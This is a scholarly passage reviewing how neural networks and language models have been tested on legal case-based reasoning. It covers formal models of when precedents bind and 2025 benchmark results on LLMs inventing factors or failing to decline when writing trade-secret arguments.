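The imputability scores are less impressive than they look because 112 of the 128 cases have a duty to repair, so a program that always found one would score 87.5%. In the other 16, the act is not imputable. If the networks made no mistakes on the 112, those with one and three hidden layers got only about five of the 16 right. Steging and colleagues report a worse result for three hidden layers, an average output of 0.875 on these cases, where the correct output was 0. The two figures don't quite agree, but either way the networks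 had mostly missed a basic requirement of the law.

The makeup of the training data suggests a reason. A share of 35.35% is 362 different cases, which equals all 112 cases with a duty to repair plus 250 of the 912 without one. On average, only about four of the 16 decisive cases would be among those 250. Each of the remaining roughly twelve differs by just one feature from three cases that do have a duty to repair, and all three were in the training data. Getting about five of the 16 right is therefore close to what one would expect from a program that stored its training cases and gave any other case the outcome of the most similar ones. The experiment doesn't establish that the networks worked this way, and those with two hidden layers got about nine right.

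### Building a test around one condition

Steging and colleagues compare their dedicated test sets to unit tests in software development, where programmers check each component of a program separately. In their method, researchers first measure a system's ordinary accuracy and continue only if it is high enough. They then use expert knowledge to build test sets that each target one part of the reasoning, and test the system on each one.

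These tests work because they vary one condition and hold the rest fixed. If a network rejects a 55-year-old applicant who also fails three other conditions, we can't tell whether it has learned the pension age. If she meets all the others, her age is the only reason to reject her. A 65-year-old woman with otherwise identical facts should be approved, and a network that gives both women the same answer has not learned the condition. Changing the age changes the correct label, as the newspaper sentence does in *Mason*, so a network can't pass by using a shortcut that works for the average case.

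The tort law results show that a test score means little unless it is compared with the score from giving the same answer in every case. Accuracy of 91% is poor when a constant answer would score 87.5%. Reporting accuracy separately for each outcome helps, as does including equal numbers of cases with each outcome.

Training on cases that differ in one decisive respect partly corrects networks' errors, and not only in cases about the welfare benefit. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij generated cases about the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights. They used a hierarchy built by legal experts, with 32 factors at the bottom and five issues at the top, much like CATO's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, networks scored 99.49 on ordinary cases but 93.09 and 94.94 on the tests for the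 two most complicated issues. After training on data in which cases without a violation failed on only one issue, the scores on those two tests rose to 98.34 and 99.08.

These improvements may come partly from familiarity with the test, because the cases used for repair closely resemble those in the dedicated tests. Neither the tests nor the repair can cover a condition that nobody thought to include, which was already a problem in 1993.

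### How far the results carry over

These networks were tiny, with at most 37 hidden units, and none had any knowledge of law or language before training. Their scores are therefore poor evidence of how often a modern language model would make the same mistakes. The test designs carry over much better, because they can be used on any system that gives answers.

The networks also received each case as a row of numbers or yes-or-no values, so nobody tested whether they could find the relevant fact in a page of prose. IBP's accuracy dropped when a program identified the factors, which suggests that this step alone can cause many errors.

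The largest gap is that the cases came from fixed rules. Hunter, a critic of neural networks in law, objected in 1999 that the 1993 experiment only simulated necessary conditions and so was not really about legal neural networks. Verheij, who co-wrote the replication, later replied in a commentary that Hunter had missed why the result mattered: the patterns in a set of decisions do not determine the rules that produced them. But he agreed that much of what is typical of law was absent, including landmark precedents, the values behind decisions, and change over time.

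The absence of precedents matters most for test design. The welfare benefit's rule determines the correct answer for every applicant, so anyone can change one fact and calculate the new outcome. This isn't always possible with precedents, because they don't settle every case.

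## Formal models of when a precedent binds, 2004–2025

To label an edited case, a researcher has to know whether the precedents still determine its outcome. HYPO and CATO could not show this because they did not decide cases.

In 1998 Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor showed how to write a precedent as two conflicting rules, one for each side, plus a statement of which rule won. The philosopher John Horty used this idea to define when a set of precedents forces an outcome. In 2004 he formalized the result model, following the legal philosopher Larry Alexander, and in 2011 he formalized the reason model, following a rival theory by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond. Horty (2025) gives the fullest account in *The Logic of Precedent*.

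### The result model

Both models start from a fact situation, which is the set of factors present in a case. In the result model, a precedent is a fact situation plus a winner. Call the factors that favor the precedent's winner P, and those that favor its loser D. The precedent forces the same outcome in a current case if two conditions hold:

- The current case has every factor in P.
- The current case has no factor favoring the loser except those in D.

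By a fortiori reasoning, the current case may have extra factors for the side that won the precedent and may lack some of the factors in D, since both changes only strengthen that side's position.

In *Mason*, the factors favoring the plaintiff (P) are F6 (security measures), F15 (unique product) and F21 (the defendant knew the information was confidential). The factors favoring the defendant (D) are F1 (disclosure in negotiations) and F16 (reverse-engineerable). Under *Mason*, a plaintiff must therefore win if F6, F15 and F21 are all present and no factors other than F1 and F16 favor the defendant.

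This model is cautious because it treats every factor on the winning side as possibly essential. In *Factors, Issues and Values* (2015), Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon calculate that CATO's 26 factors allow 67,108,864 different pairings of plaintiff factors with defendant factors. *Mason* settles 4,096 of these, or one in 16,384. The largest collection of coded trade secret cases they mention has 186 cases, so a case base of this kind will inevitably leave most conceivable cases open. Some of the 67 million pairings are impossible, such as those in which a plaintiff both took security measures and took none, but removing them would make little difference.

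### The reason model

Lamond proposed that a precedent binds later courts to the earlier court's judgment about which reasons outweigh which. In Horty's version, a reason is a set of factors that all favor the same side. A precedent has a fact situation, a winner and a rule, and the rule contains the reason that the court treated as sufficient for its decision. That reason may include all the factors in the case that favored the winner or only some of them.

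The decision creates a ranking. Every reason that includes all of R ranks above every reason made up only of factors in D.

Suppose the rule in *Mason* was "F6 and F21, so plaintiff". The decision then ranks {F6, F21} above {F1, F16}, {F1} and {F16}. Plaintiff reasons that add factors to {F6, F21}, such as {F6, F15, F21}, also rank above all three. The decision does not rank {F6} or {F15} alone above anything, and it leaves every reason containing F10 (secrets disclosed to outsiders) unranked.

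A case base is inconsistent if its decisions rank one reason above another and also the reverse. If the case base is consistent, a court may decide a new case for either side, using any rule that fits the facts, as long as the case base stays consistent. The case is forced if every permitted decision has the same winner, and open otherwise.

Trying out every possible decision would be tedious, but Prakken, in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* (2021), proves that there is a shortcut. With a consistent case base, a case is forced for one side exactly when that side won a precedent that meets these two conditions:

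- The current case has every factor in R.
- The current case has no factor favoring the loser except those in D.

This model differs from the result model only in using R instead of P. If a court relied on every factor that favored its decision, R and P are the same and the two models agree.

In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty proves that the reason model permits the same decisions as the familiar account of distinguishing, in which a court may narrow a precedent's rule as long as earlier outcomes stay the same.

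The theory needs three labels because a case can be forced for the plaintiff, forced for the defendant or open. In *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) write the third label as "?". They describe precedents as constraints on a classifier, a function that assigns one of the three labels to every fact situation. If the classifier assigns a win to one side, it must still do so when that side gains factors or the other side loses some. A case base is consistent exactly when some classifier meets this condition and agrees with all the precedents.

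### Changing the facts of *Mason*

The table shows what the two models imply for six fact situations, using the rule "F6 and F21, so plaintiff". The first three rows use *Mason* as the only precedent. The last three add an invented precedent, *Tavern*, which has all of *Mason*'s factors plus F10. The defendant won *Tavern* on the rule "F10, so defendant".

| Current case | Plaintiff's factors | Defendant's factors | Result model | Reason model |
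|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mason* without F16 | F6, F15, F21 | F1 | Plaintiff | Plaintiff |
| *Mason* without F15 | F6, F21 | F1, F16 | Open | Plaintiff |
| *Mason* with F10 | F6, F15, F21 | F1, F10, F16 | Open | Open |
| *Tavern* without F15 | F6, F21 | F1, F10, F16 | Defendant | Defendant |
| *Tavern* without F15, with F12 | F6, F12, F21 | F1, F10, F16 | Open | Open |
| *Tavern* without F1, F15 and F16 | F6, F21 | F10 | Open | Defendant |

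If F16 is removed, the distillery's only remaining factor is F1. To decide for the distillery, a court would have to rank {F1} above {F6, F21}, but *Mason* established the opposite ranking, so the plaintiff must win. The result model gives the same outcome because all three of the plaintiff's original factors are still present.

If F15 (unique product) is removed, the distillery's best reason is {F1, F16} and the plaintiff still has {F6, F21}. Under the reason model, *Mason* established that {F6, F21} outweighs {F1, F16}, so the plaintiff must win. Under the result model, *Mason* established only that F6, F15 and F21 together outweigh F1 and F16. A court could therefore conclude that the unique product made the difference in *Mason* and decide for the distillery.

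Adding F10 (the plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders) leaves the case open, because nothing in *Mason* shows how much that factor matters. A court may rank {F10} above {F6, F15, F21} and decide for the distillery, or rank {F6, F21} above {F1, F10, F16} and decide for the plaintiff. If it decides for the distillery, its rule has to include F10, since a decision based only on F1 and F16 would contradict *Mason*.

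If a court takes the first of these options, the case base gains *Tavern*, which ranks {F10} above {F6, F15, F21} and above every smaller reason made from those three factors. This ranking is compatible with *Mason*, which ranks plaintiff reasons only above F1 and F16.

If a plaintiff has F6 and F21 and faces F1, F10 and F16, the defendant must win. *Mason* doesn't require a decision for this plaintiff because the plaintiff in *Mason* did not face F10. *Tavern* applies because F10 is present and this plaintiff has no factor that the plaintiff in *Tavern* lacked. A decision for the plaintiff would rank {F6, F21}, or part of it, above {F10}, which would contradict *Tavern*.

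Suppose we add F12, the fact that the plaintiff had restricted what the outsiders could do with the information. The court is then free again to decide for either side. It may decide for the plaintiff if its rule includes F12, because *Tavern* doesn't rank {F10} above any reason that includes F12. It may also decide for the defendant on F10, because neither precedent ranks anything above F10.

The last row shows the difference between the models from the defendant's side. In the reason model, F10 was enough to win *Tavern*, so the defendant doesn't need F1 or F16. In the result model, a court could treat either as essential.

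### Which rule did the court adopt?

The reason model can label more cases than the result model, but someone has to decide what the court's rule was. The court in *Mason* doesn't state its rule in terms of factors. *Precedential Constraint* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2021) uses the rule "F15 and F21, so plaintiff" when applying the reason model to the case.

Under Bench-Capon and Atkinson's rule, removing F15 from *Mason* makes the case open, whereas removing F6 leaves it forced for the plaintiff. Under the rule "F6 and F21, so plaintiff", these two labels are swapped. Their own footnote supports using F6. The Alabama court noted that other courts had protected secrets that competent people could easily duplicate, and Bench-Capon and Atkinson take this to suggest that security measures (F6), not uniqueness (F15), defeated F16.

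A court may also give several reasons, each sufficient on its own. Bench-Capon and Atkinson discuss an example from the philosopher Adam Rigoni, a case in which a defendant recovered attorney's fees on three separate grounds. They suggest recording a rule for each ground. The result model avoids these disputes, but it leaves far more cases open.

For an invented precedent there is nothing to dispute, because its author can state the rule.

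### Dividing a case into issues

Both models compare whole cases, so a factor that has nothing to do with a precedent's reasoning can distinguish it. Bench-Capon and Atkinson give an example with two precedents, both won by the plaintiff. In the first, security measures (F6) outweighed reverse engineerability (F16). In the second, restrictions on outsiders (F12) outweighed disclosures to them (F10). A new case has all four factors. It seems like an easy win for the plaintiff, but the reason model leaves the outcome open because F10 distinguishes the first precedent and F16 distinguishes the second.

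Their solution is to apply the reason model separately to each issue that a trade secret plaintiff has to win. They demonstrate it by treating *Mason* as the undecided case and using two real precedents that plaintiffs won:

- In *K & G*, a dispute about oil tools, a unique product (F15) outweighed reverse engineerability (F16) on the issue of whether the information was valuable.
- In *National Instrument Labs*, the defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential (F21) outweighed disclosure in negotiations (F1) on the issue of a confidential relationship.

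Neither precedent forces the outcome of *Mason* as a whole, because the plaintiff in *K & G* had not disclosed anything in negotiations and the information in *National Instrument Labs* was not coded as reverse-engineerable. When each precedent governs only its own issue, these differences don't matter, and the plaintiff wins both contested issues, which forces the outcome of the case.

Dividing cases in this way also makes the number of possible comparisons manageable. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues consider five issues, each with three factors per side. This gives 64 comparisons per issue, or 320 in total, instead of 67 million. They think this is why IBP, which reasoned by issue, abstained only once.

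Comparing cases by issue instead of as wholes changes the labels for some edited versions of *Mason*. Suppose we add both F10 and F12. If we compare whole cases, the result stays open, even if we add the real precedent *Televation* to the case base. The plaintiff won *Televation* despite having disclosed the secret to outsiders, because it had restricted those disclosures, but it had not disclosed anything in negotiations. If we compare the cases by issue, *Televation* settles whether the plaintiff kept the information secret and *Mason* settles the other contested issues, so the plaintiff must win.

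Removing F15 can leave the outcome open, force a decision for the plaintiff or force one for the defendant, depending on the model and on which issues F6 is assigned to. Bench-Capon and Atkinson assign F6 to the issue of secrecy and F15 to the issue of value. Without F15, the plaintiff has no factor to weigh against F16 on value, so the distillery should win that issue and therefore the case. But their footnote suggests that F6 could also count toward value. In that case, F6 outranks F16 on that issue under *Mason*, and the plaintiff must win.

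### Factors between the facts and the issues

CATO's hierarchy also has abstract factors between the 26 factors and the issues, and researchers disagree about whether decisions at this middle level bind later courts. In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (2023), Ilaria Canavotto and Horty argue that such decisions can bind, using the example of two parents, Jo and Jack, who treat each other's decisions about their children as precedents.

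Canavotto and Horty discuss an example in which Jo decides whether to give Emma ice cream. Emma folded her clothes and turned in her homework, but she also threw toys on the floor and was inattentive in class. Jo decides that Emma behaved at home because she folded her clothes, and misbehaved at school because she was inattentive. Jo ranks good behavior at home above misbehavior at school and gives Emma the ice cream. Then Max, who made his bed but interrupted his teacher, asks Jack for ice cream. Max and Emma share no basic factors, so a model that uses only those factors would let Jack decide either way. Canavotto and Horty argue that Jack must say yes, because Max also behaved at home and misbehaved at school.

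Removing the middle level can also force a decision in a case that would otherwise be open. Suppose Emma only folded her clothes, turned in her homework and was inattentive. Jo decides that the homework outweighs the inattention, so Emma did not misbehave at school, and gives her ice cream for behaving at home. If we remove the middle level in the way Canavotto and Horty define, the decision ranks folded clothes above inattention. A child who folded his clothes and was inattentive, but did not turn in his homework, would then have to get ice cream. With the middle level, his case is open, because Jo never had to weigh good behavior at home against misbehavior at school.

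In *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon (2023) argues that only the basic factors should bind. In the second example, he thinks Jo's reason should include the homework as well as the folded clothes, which would leave the boy's case open even without the middle level.

To challenge the first example, Bench-Capon compares *Mason* with *MBL v. Diekman*, a real case that the defendant won. Both plaintiffs took security measures, but Mason's recipe could be reverse-engineered (F16), while MBL's information was already known to competitors (F20). If we group F16 and F20 under "availability" and put security measures under "protection", *Mason* implies that protection outranks availability, so MBL should have won. MBL lost, presumably because security measures do little to protect information that competitors already have. He concludes that factors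 of different strength should not share a heading if courts' rankings apply to the headings.

This is a good objection to that particular hierarchy, which Bench-Capon drew up to illustrate the problem. Canavotto and Horty concede that he may be right about trade secret law, but they defend the middle level as part of a broader theory of reasoning about norms, in which people may decide using concepts such as "behaved at home".

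This disagreement affects test labels. If we replace F16 with F20 in *Mason*, comparing basic factors leaves the case open, but Bench-Capon's hierarchy requires the issue of value to be decided for the plaintiff. It would be unfair to mark either answer wrong unless the question specifies which formal model to use.

### Differences of degree

The models described so far use CATO's factors, which leave out differences of degree. Horty and Rigoni have extended the models to dimensions like HYPO's. Bench-Capon and Atkinson use the example of a tax dispute about whether someone who moved abroad had changed fiscal domicile. Suppose a court rules that an absence of 18 months counts as long. In the result model, every absence of at least 18 months must then count as long. If the court's stated reason was that the absence exceeded 12 months, the reason model extends this to every absence of more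 than 12 months.

It is often hard to say whether a particular value favors either side. Prakken therefore proposes a model that requires knowing only which side benefits when the value rises or falls. For example, if a defendant won when the plaintiff had made disclosures to 100 outsiders, a defendant must also win when the number is 150 and everything else is the same. The precedent leaves the outcome open when the number is five, and the model does not require deciding whether five disclosures favor either side.

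In *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint* (2023), Bench-Capon and Atkinson argue that this complicates the theory unnecessarily. In their two-stage account, a court first uses the facts, including matters of degree, to decide which factors are present, and then compares those factors with the ones in the precedents. Precedents can guide both stages. In *Emery v. Marcan*, for instance, the court said that showing drawings to a limited number of outsiders for a particular purpose did not necessarily destroy secrecy. On this view, a sentence saying that Mason once told a friend the recipe might not add F10, and precedent would then still force a decision for the plaintiff.

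Factors that represent different degrees of the same thing cause another problem. Suppose a defendant won because the plaintiff had disclosed a secret to outsiders (F10), and a later plaintiff disclosed a secret in a public forum (F27). The second defendant has a stronger position, but the precedent doesn't include F27, so the model leaves the case open. Bench-Capon and Atkinson fix this by including the weaker factor whenever the stronger one is present.

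The fix labels the version of *Mason* in which Mason published the recipe in a newspaper. The sentence about publication adds F27, and the fix also adds F10. If *Tavern* is in the case base, the distillery must win. If *Mason* is the only precedent, the case is open under both models, even though Mason loses under the law because it requires secrecy. IBP's designers handled a similar problem by marking some factors as "knockout" factors, which an opponent could not easily explain away.

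### Precedents that contradict each other

Real courts sometimes contradict one another. The reason model as defined above then no longer works, because no new decision can make an inconsistent case base consistent. *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022) develops Horty's suggestion that courts should only have to avoid adding new contradictions.

In one of her examples, three people ask to change their fiscal domicile after moving abroad:

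- Mr. A spent only one month abroad but had a permanent job there. His home country won because of the short stay.
- Mrs. B also spent one month abroad and had a permanent job there, and she had opened a bank account too. She won because of the job.
- Mr. C spent one month abroad and had a permanent job there, but he still owned a house in his home country.

The first two decisions contradict each other about whether a permanent job outweighs a short stay. But Mr. C's case is weaker than Mrs. B's because of the house, so her win doesn't support him. His home country's case is at least as strong as it was against Mr. A, so the home country must win.

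Canavotto proves that this approach never requires a court to decide for both sides, but it can still change labels. Suppose a second court had decided a case with exactly *Mason*'s five factors for the defendant, on the rule "F16, so defendant". The original facts of *Mason* would then be open, since each outcome would have a precedent behind it. Adding F10 would force a decision for the defendant, because F10 makes the facts worse for the plaintiff and only the second precedent would still apply. When *Mason* was the only precedent, the same edit left the case open.

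### Is following a precedent a kind of analogy?

In a 2008 article, *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) Is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) about Analogy*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer disagreed with psychologists, who often use legal precedent as an example of analogical reasoning. People who use an analogy choose a helpful comparison from many candidates to make a better decision, but a judge bound by a precedent has to follow it even if the judge thinks it leads to a worse decision.

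Alexander and Emily Sherwin are skeptical of legal analogy in general. They argue that any two cases are alike in countless ways, so a judge needs a principle to pick out the similarities that matter, and can then decide the case from that principle without the comparison. In their view, precedents bind through the rules that courts announce, and a later court must apply those rules unless it has the power to overrule them. This would change the labels again. If "F6 and F21, so plaintiff" were a strict rule, adding F10 to *Mason* would leave the case forced for the plaintiff, and the court in *Tavern* could have reached its decision only by overruling *Mason*.

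Schauer and the psychologist Barbara Spellman defended analogy against this skepticism in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* (2017). They argued that experienced lawyers may recognize an important similarity because of their training, without first working out a rule. This is plausible, since experts in other fields also notice patterns that beginners miss. Their argument doesn't affect Schauer's earlier point, because recognizing that two cases are alike is different from having to follow the older one.

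Overall similarity does not determine when a precedent binds, and on this point the formal models support Schauer. A case with all five of *Mason*'s factors plus F10 could be decided either way, but the reason model requires a decision for the plaintiff in a case with only F6 and F21, two of the five. Prakken's shortcut checks only whether certain factors are present and others absent, not how similar the two cases are.

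But the models don't require the strict rules that Alexander and Sherwin have in mind. *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, which Horty and Bench-Capon published in 2012, reconciles the reason model with the traditional view that precedents create rules, as long as the rules are defeasible, meaning they can have exceptions. We can describe the court in *Tavern* as making an exception to *Mason*'s rule or as ranking a reason that *Mason* had left unranked, and the labels are the same under both descriptions.

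Atkinson and Bench-Capon addressed this choice directly in their 2019 paper *Reasoning with Legal Cases: Analogy or Rule Application?* Their later two-stage account suggests that the answer depends on the stage. Once the factors are known, they treat precedents as rules with priorities, which a program can apply mechanically. Deciding which factors are present leaves more room for analogy. For example, a judge may have to decide whether showing a recipe to a visiting cousin is enough like earlier disclosures to count as F10, which a list of factors can't settle.

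This limits what we can infer about a language model from a correct answer. If the prompt lists the factors and the model correctly labels a forced case, it may have compared the precedents, applied a rule or checked one list against another. The answer alone is not evidence of analogical reasoning. That term fits better when a model has to recognize a factor in unfamiliar facts, or see that Max's situation has the same structure as Emma's although the two situations share no basic factors.

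A correct answer also doesn't always show that the model followed the precedent, since it might have favored the same side without one. A better check is to reverse the outcome of *Tavern*, so that the plaintiff wins it on F6 and F21, and ask again about the case where F6 and F21 favor the plaintiff and F1, F10 and F16 favor the defendant. The original precedent forced a decision for the defendant in that case, and the reversed one forces a decision for the plaintiff, so a model that follows the precedent has to change its answer.

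## Language models writing arguments that distinguish precedents, 2025

In an open case, both sides have something to argue. CATO could write such arguments, but only because its designers had programmed every move by hand. In *Generating Case-Based Legal Arguments with LLMs*, a pilot presented in Munich in March 2025, Morgan Gray, Li Zhang and Kevin Ashley instead described the three-ply form (point, response, rebuttal) in a prompt and had language models write the arguments.

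People judged the results. The models could produce basic case-based arguments with a coherent structure, but *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, a follow-up by Zhang, Gray and colleagues, describes two problems found in the pilot. The models sometimes relied on factors that were not in the cases, and sometimes wrote an argument when they should have declined.

### Scoring arguments automatically

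The follow-up, presented in June 2025, measured these errors without human judges. Each test item has a current case and two precedents, all generated by a program and written as lists of CATO factors. Each case has about 12 factors, more than twice as many as *Mason*. Because the models were given the factors, the test did not measure whether they could find them in a court opinion.

The prompt explains trade secret claims, gives a worked example with a complete argument, and asks for the three plies. Its first instruction, marked "IMPORTANT", is that if the current case has no factor in common with the precedents, the model should say so and stop.

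GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, then reads each argument and lists the factors it attributes to each of the three cases. Comparing these lists with the input gives three scores:

- Hallucination accuracy starts at 100% and falls with every invented factor, meaning one attributed to a case that doesn't have it. The number of invented factors is divided by the number of factors in the input.
- Factor use is the share of the factors in the input that the argument attributes to the right case.
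- The abstention rate is the share of impossible items on which the model stops as instructed.

Suppose the three cases have 36 factors in total, and an argument includes 27 of them correctly, along with three invented ones. Its hallucination accuracy is 91.7% and its factor use is 75%.

Each of the three tests had 30 items. In the standard test, the plaintiff won the first precedent and the defendant won the second. In the swapped test, it was the other way around. In the last test, the current case shared no factor with either precedent, so the model should have declined to write an argument.

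| Model | Hallucination accuracy: standard | Swapped | No shared factor | Factor use: standard | Swapped | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.64% | 97.36% | 99.16% | 85.22% | 76.61% | 86.67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.95% | 96.79% | 88.42% | 42.47% | 49.55% | 0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 96.36% | 97.83% | 91.55% | 77.51% | 74.62% | 3.33% |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.39% | 93.53% | 84.91% | 64.63% | 61.42% | 0% |
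| Llama-4-Maverick | 96.96% | 98.15% | 94.35% | 53.95% | 51.40% | 50.00% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 96.45% | 97.21% | 86.69% | 69.47% | 63.77% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 91.38% | 90.26% | 88.94% | 72.61% | 69.58% | 23.33% |
| Qwen-QWQ-32B | 91.73% | 90.83% | 90.08% | 61.40% | 52.51% | 56.67% |

### What the standard test measures

All eight models scored above 90% for hallucination accuracy on the standard test, but the measure favors models that attribute few factors. For every 100 factors in the input, GPT-4o-mini attributed about 42 correctly and invented about three, so roughly one in 15 of its attributions was false. For GPT-4o, the rate was about one in 240.

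Leaving factors out was the more common problem. In one argument, Llama-3-8B overlooked that the current case and the plaintiff's precedent shared F7 (employee brought tools). In the rebuttal, it also failed to mention that only the current plaintiff had restricted disclosures to outsiders (F12), which was a good distinction.

Neither score checks whether a difference helps the side that raises it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their test items with a small example:

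| Case | Winner | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| Current case | Undecided | F4(p), F5(d), F23(d) |
| First precedent | Plaintiff | F2(p), F4(p), F16(d) |
| Second precedent | Defendant | F2(p), F5(d), F12(p) |

The plaintiff cites the first precedent because of F4. The defendant can distinguish it by pointing to F2, which only the precedent has, and to F5 and F23, which only the current case has. The defendant then cites the second precedent because of F5, and the plaintiff can distinguish that one by pointing to F4.

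This argument makes no mistakes, but it scores only 67% because it uses six of the nine factors in the input. The plaintiff could raise the score to 89% by adding that the second precedent involved a bribe (F2) and restricted disclosures (F12), while the current case involves neither. Adding this would be a mistake, one that law professors see in their students, because the defendant won the second precedent despite those two factors, so their absence makes the current plaintiff's position weaker.

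### Swapping the precedents

In the prompt's worked example, the plaintiff cites the first precedent. In the swapped test, a model that copied this pattern would have the plaintiff cite a precedent that the defendant won. To avoid this, the model has to check which side won each precedent.

This is a sensible way to test whether a model follows the input or the template, but the published scores don't show which it does. A model that cites the wrong precedent but lists its factors accurately loses nothing on either score. Hallucination accuracy hardly changed between the two tests, which would be expected whether or not the models chose the right precedent.

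Factor use fell for seven of the eight models, by almost nine percentage points for GPT-4o and Qwen. The swap may have confused the models. But the paper is unclear about whether the swapped items were the standard ones reordered or a newly generated set. If the cases were new, some of the change could be due to chance.

Recording which precedent each side cited would have fixed the main problem, but a model could still pass by reading the word "Plaintiff" or "Defendant" next to each precedent, without comparing any facts.

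### Arguing from precedents with nothing in common

The last test gave clearer results. GPT-4o correctly declined to make an argument in 26 of 30 cases, Qwen in 17 and Llama-4-Maverick in 15. DeepSeek's model declined in seven, Llama-3-70B in one, and the other three never did. In a few of the failures, the model did say that no argument was possible but didn't use the required phrase.

Llama-3-70B had the second-highest factor use on the standard test, so a model that can write a fairly complete argument won't necessarily notice when there is no argument to make. The copying program from the first section has the same weakness, because some known case is always the most similar, even if it has nothing relevant in common with the current one.

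This can happen even when a model restates the instruction. DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that it should first look for common factors and stop if there were none, but then falsely stated that F6 and F21 were present in both the current case and the first precedent. The worked example in the prompt also lists F6 and F21 as shared factors, so the model may have copied them, though with 12 factors per case the match could easily be a coincidence.

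Zhang and colleagues interpret the failures as mostly a problem with following instructions and write that the resulting arguments did not misattribute factors, but their own results contradict this. GPT-4o-mini never declined, and its score of 88.42% works out to about four invented factors per argument. Any shared factor that a model claims in this test must be invented. A model could avoid this only by drawing no analogy, as when GPT-4o just listed factors in the current case that favored the plaintiff.

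### One model grading another

All of these scores depend on GPT-4.1 reading the arguments correctly. Zhang and colleagues spot-checked its work and found its accuracy high, but they did not report an error rate or compare its factor lists with a full set made by people.

Other researchers have found good reasons to distrust models as legal graders. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a model's grades for answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from human examiners' grades. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, people judged GPT-5.4's reasoning about European human rights cases more strictly than models did.

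GPT-4.1's job was easier because it didn't have to judge the quality of the arguments. The arguments mostly name factors by number, so the main risk is assigning a factor to the wrong case. For example, "the current case lacks F5, which was present in the precedent" mentions both cases, but only the precedent has F5. Such errors could matter when two models are a percentage point apart, but they are unlikely to explain the difference between GPT-4o's factor use and GPT-4o-mini's. They matter even less for abstention, because a model that declines writes a fixed phrase.

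### Adding a model that checks the argument

Zhang and Ashley (2025), in *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, tried to reduce these errors by having language models in separate roles check each ply:

1. A writer drafts the ply.
2. A "factor analyst" compares the draft with the factor lists and reports invented factors. It orders a stop if the cited precedent shares no factor with the current case, or if the other side won it.
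3. An "argument polisher" looks for unused factors and unclear passages.
4. The writer revises the draft at most once, and the other two check it again.

They compared this "reflective" method with three others: a single model, a single model told not to invent factors and to decline when an argument had no basis, and two models that debated without any checking. Each case had four to six factors, fewer than before, and there were 90 items of each kind.

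The only new kind of item was "mismatched", in which each side was assigned a precedent that the opposite side had won. The correct response was again to decline, and the table shows how often each method did so.

| Model | Items | Single model | With extra instructions | Debate without checking | Reflective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Mismatched | 0% | 8.89% | 0% | 73.33% |
| GPT-4o | No shared factor | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.33% |
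| GPT-4o-mini | Mismatched | 0% | 1.11% | 0% | 92.22% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No shared factor | 0% | 17.78% | 0% | 26.67% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Mismatched | 0% | 8.89% | 1.11% | 87.78% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | No shared factor | 5.56% | 11.11% | 6.67% | 87.78% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Mismatched | 1.11% | 2.22% | 1.11% | 92.22% |
| Llama-4-Scout | No shared factor | 0% | 0% | 0% | 42.22% |

The improvement is large, but the comparison was unfair to the single models. GPT-4o had declined 87% of the time in the earlier study and now never did, although the shorter lists should have been easier to compare. The change in prompt is the most likely reason. The earlier prompt began with an explicit rule about common factors. The new one ended by asking the model to state clearly if a step had no valid argument, and it never mentioned "TERMINATE", the output that counted as declining, whereas the factor analyst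 was given the exact rule. A fairer comparison is with the models given extra instructions to decline, which did so at most 18% of the time.

The method worked much better on mismatched items than on items with no shared factor, except with Llama-4-Maverick, where the rates were equal. A model can find a mismatch by reading one word, the precedent's winner, but it has to compare two lists to find that two cases share nothing. With GPT-4o, the reflective method failed to catch 78 of the 90 cases with no shared factor, all of which a few lines of ordinary code would have caught.

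Declining may also not always be the right response to mismatched items. In Zhang and Ashley's example, the plaintiff can't use the assigned precedent but could cite the other one, which its plaintiff won even though the nondisclosure agreement was not specific (F5). The current case has the same weakness, and showing that a weakness is not fatal is one of CATO's eight moves. In the earlier study's swapped test, models were supposed to choose the helpful precedent themselves, but here a model that did so would be marked wrong.

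The other scores improved less. Compared with a single model, factor use on ordinary items rose from 87.47% to 90.30% for GPT-4o and from 76.60% to 88.58% for GPT-4o-mini. On items with no shared factor, GPT-4o's hallucination accuracy rose from 87.63% to 94.63%. GPT-4o declined to write an argument in too few of these cases to explain most of the gain, so the checking probably also removed some invented factors. With Llama-4-Maverick, however, the debate without checking scored slightly higher on this measure, at 97.67% against 96.47% with checking.

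The prompt for writing arguments may have encouraged mistakes. Its worked example attributes F12 to the current case and lists F5 as a factor that case shares with the defendant's precedent, but the current case has neither factor. A model that imitated the example closely would learn to invent factors.

### Evidence from 2026

*Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (2026) tested other ways of having several models discuss a legal question. The extra calls did not seem to improve the models' reasoning, and changing the number of rounds made little difference. Although the task was different, these findings fit the results for debate without checking, which almost never led a model to decline. The reflective method probably helped because of its check against the factor lists rather than the additional discussion.

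Ashley's laboratory has since been working on hybrids that combine language models with parts of the older programs. *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation* (Ashley, 2026) describes the older knowledge-based models as passé, but their argument schemes can still guide what a language model writes. A hybrid could use a conventional program to compare factor lists, which would remove the errors that the factor analyst missed.

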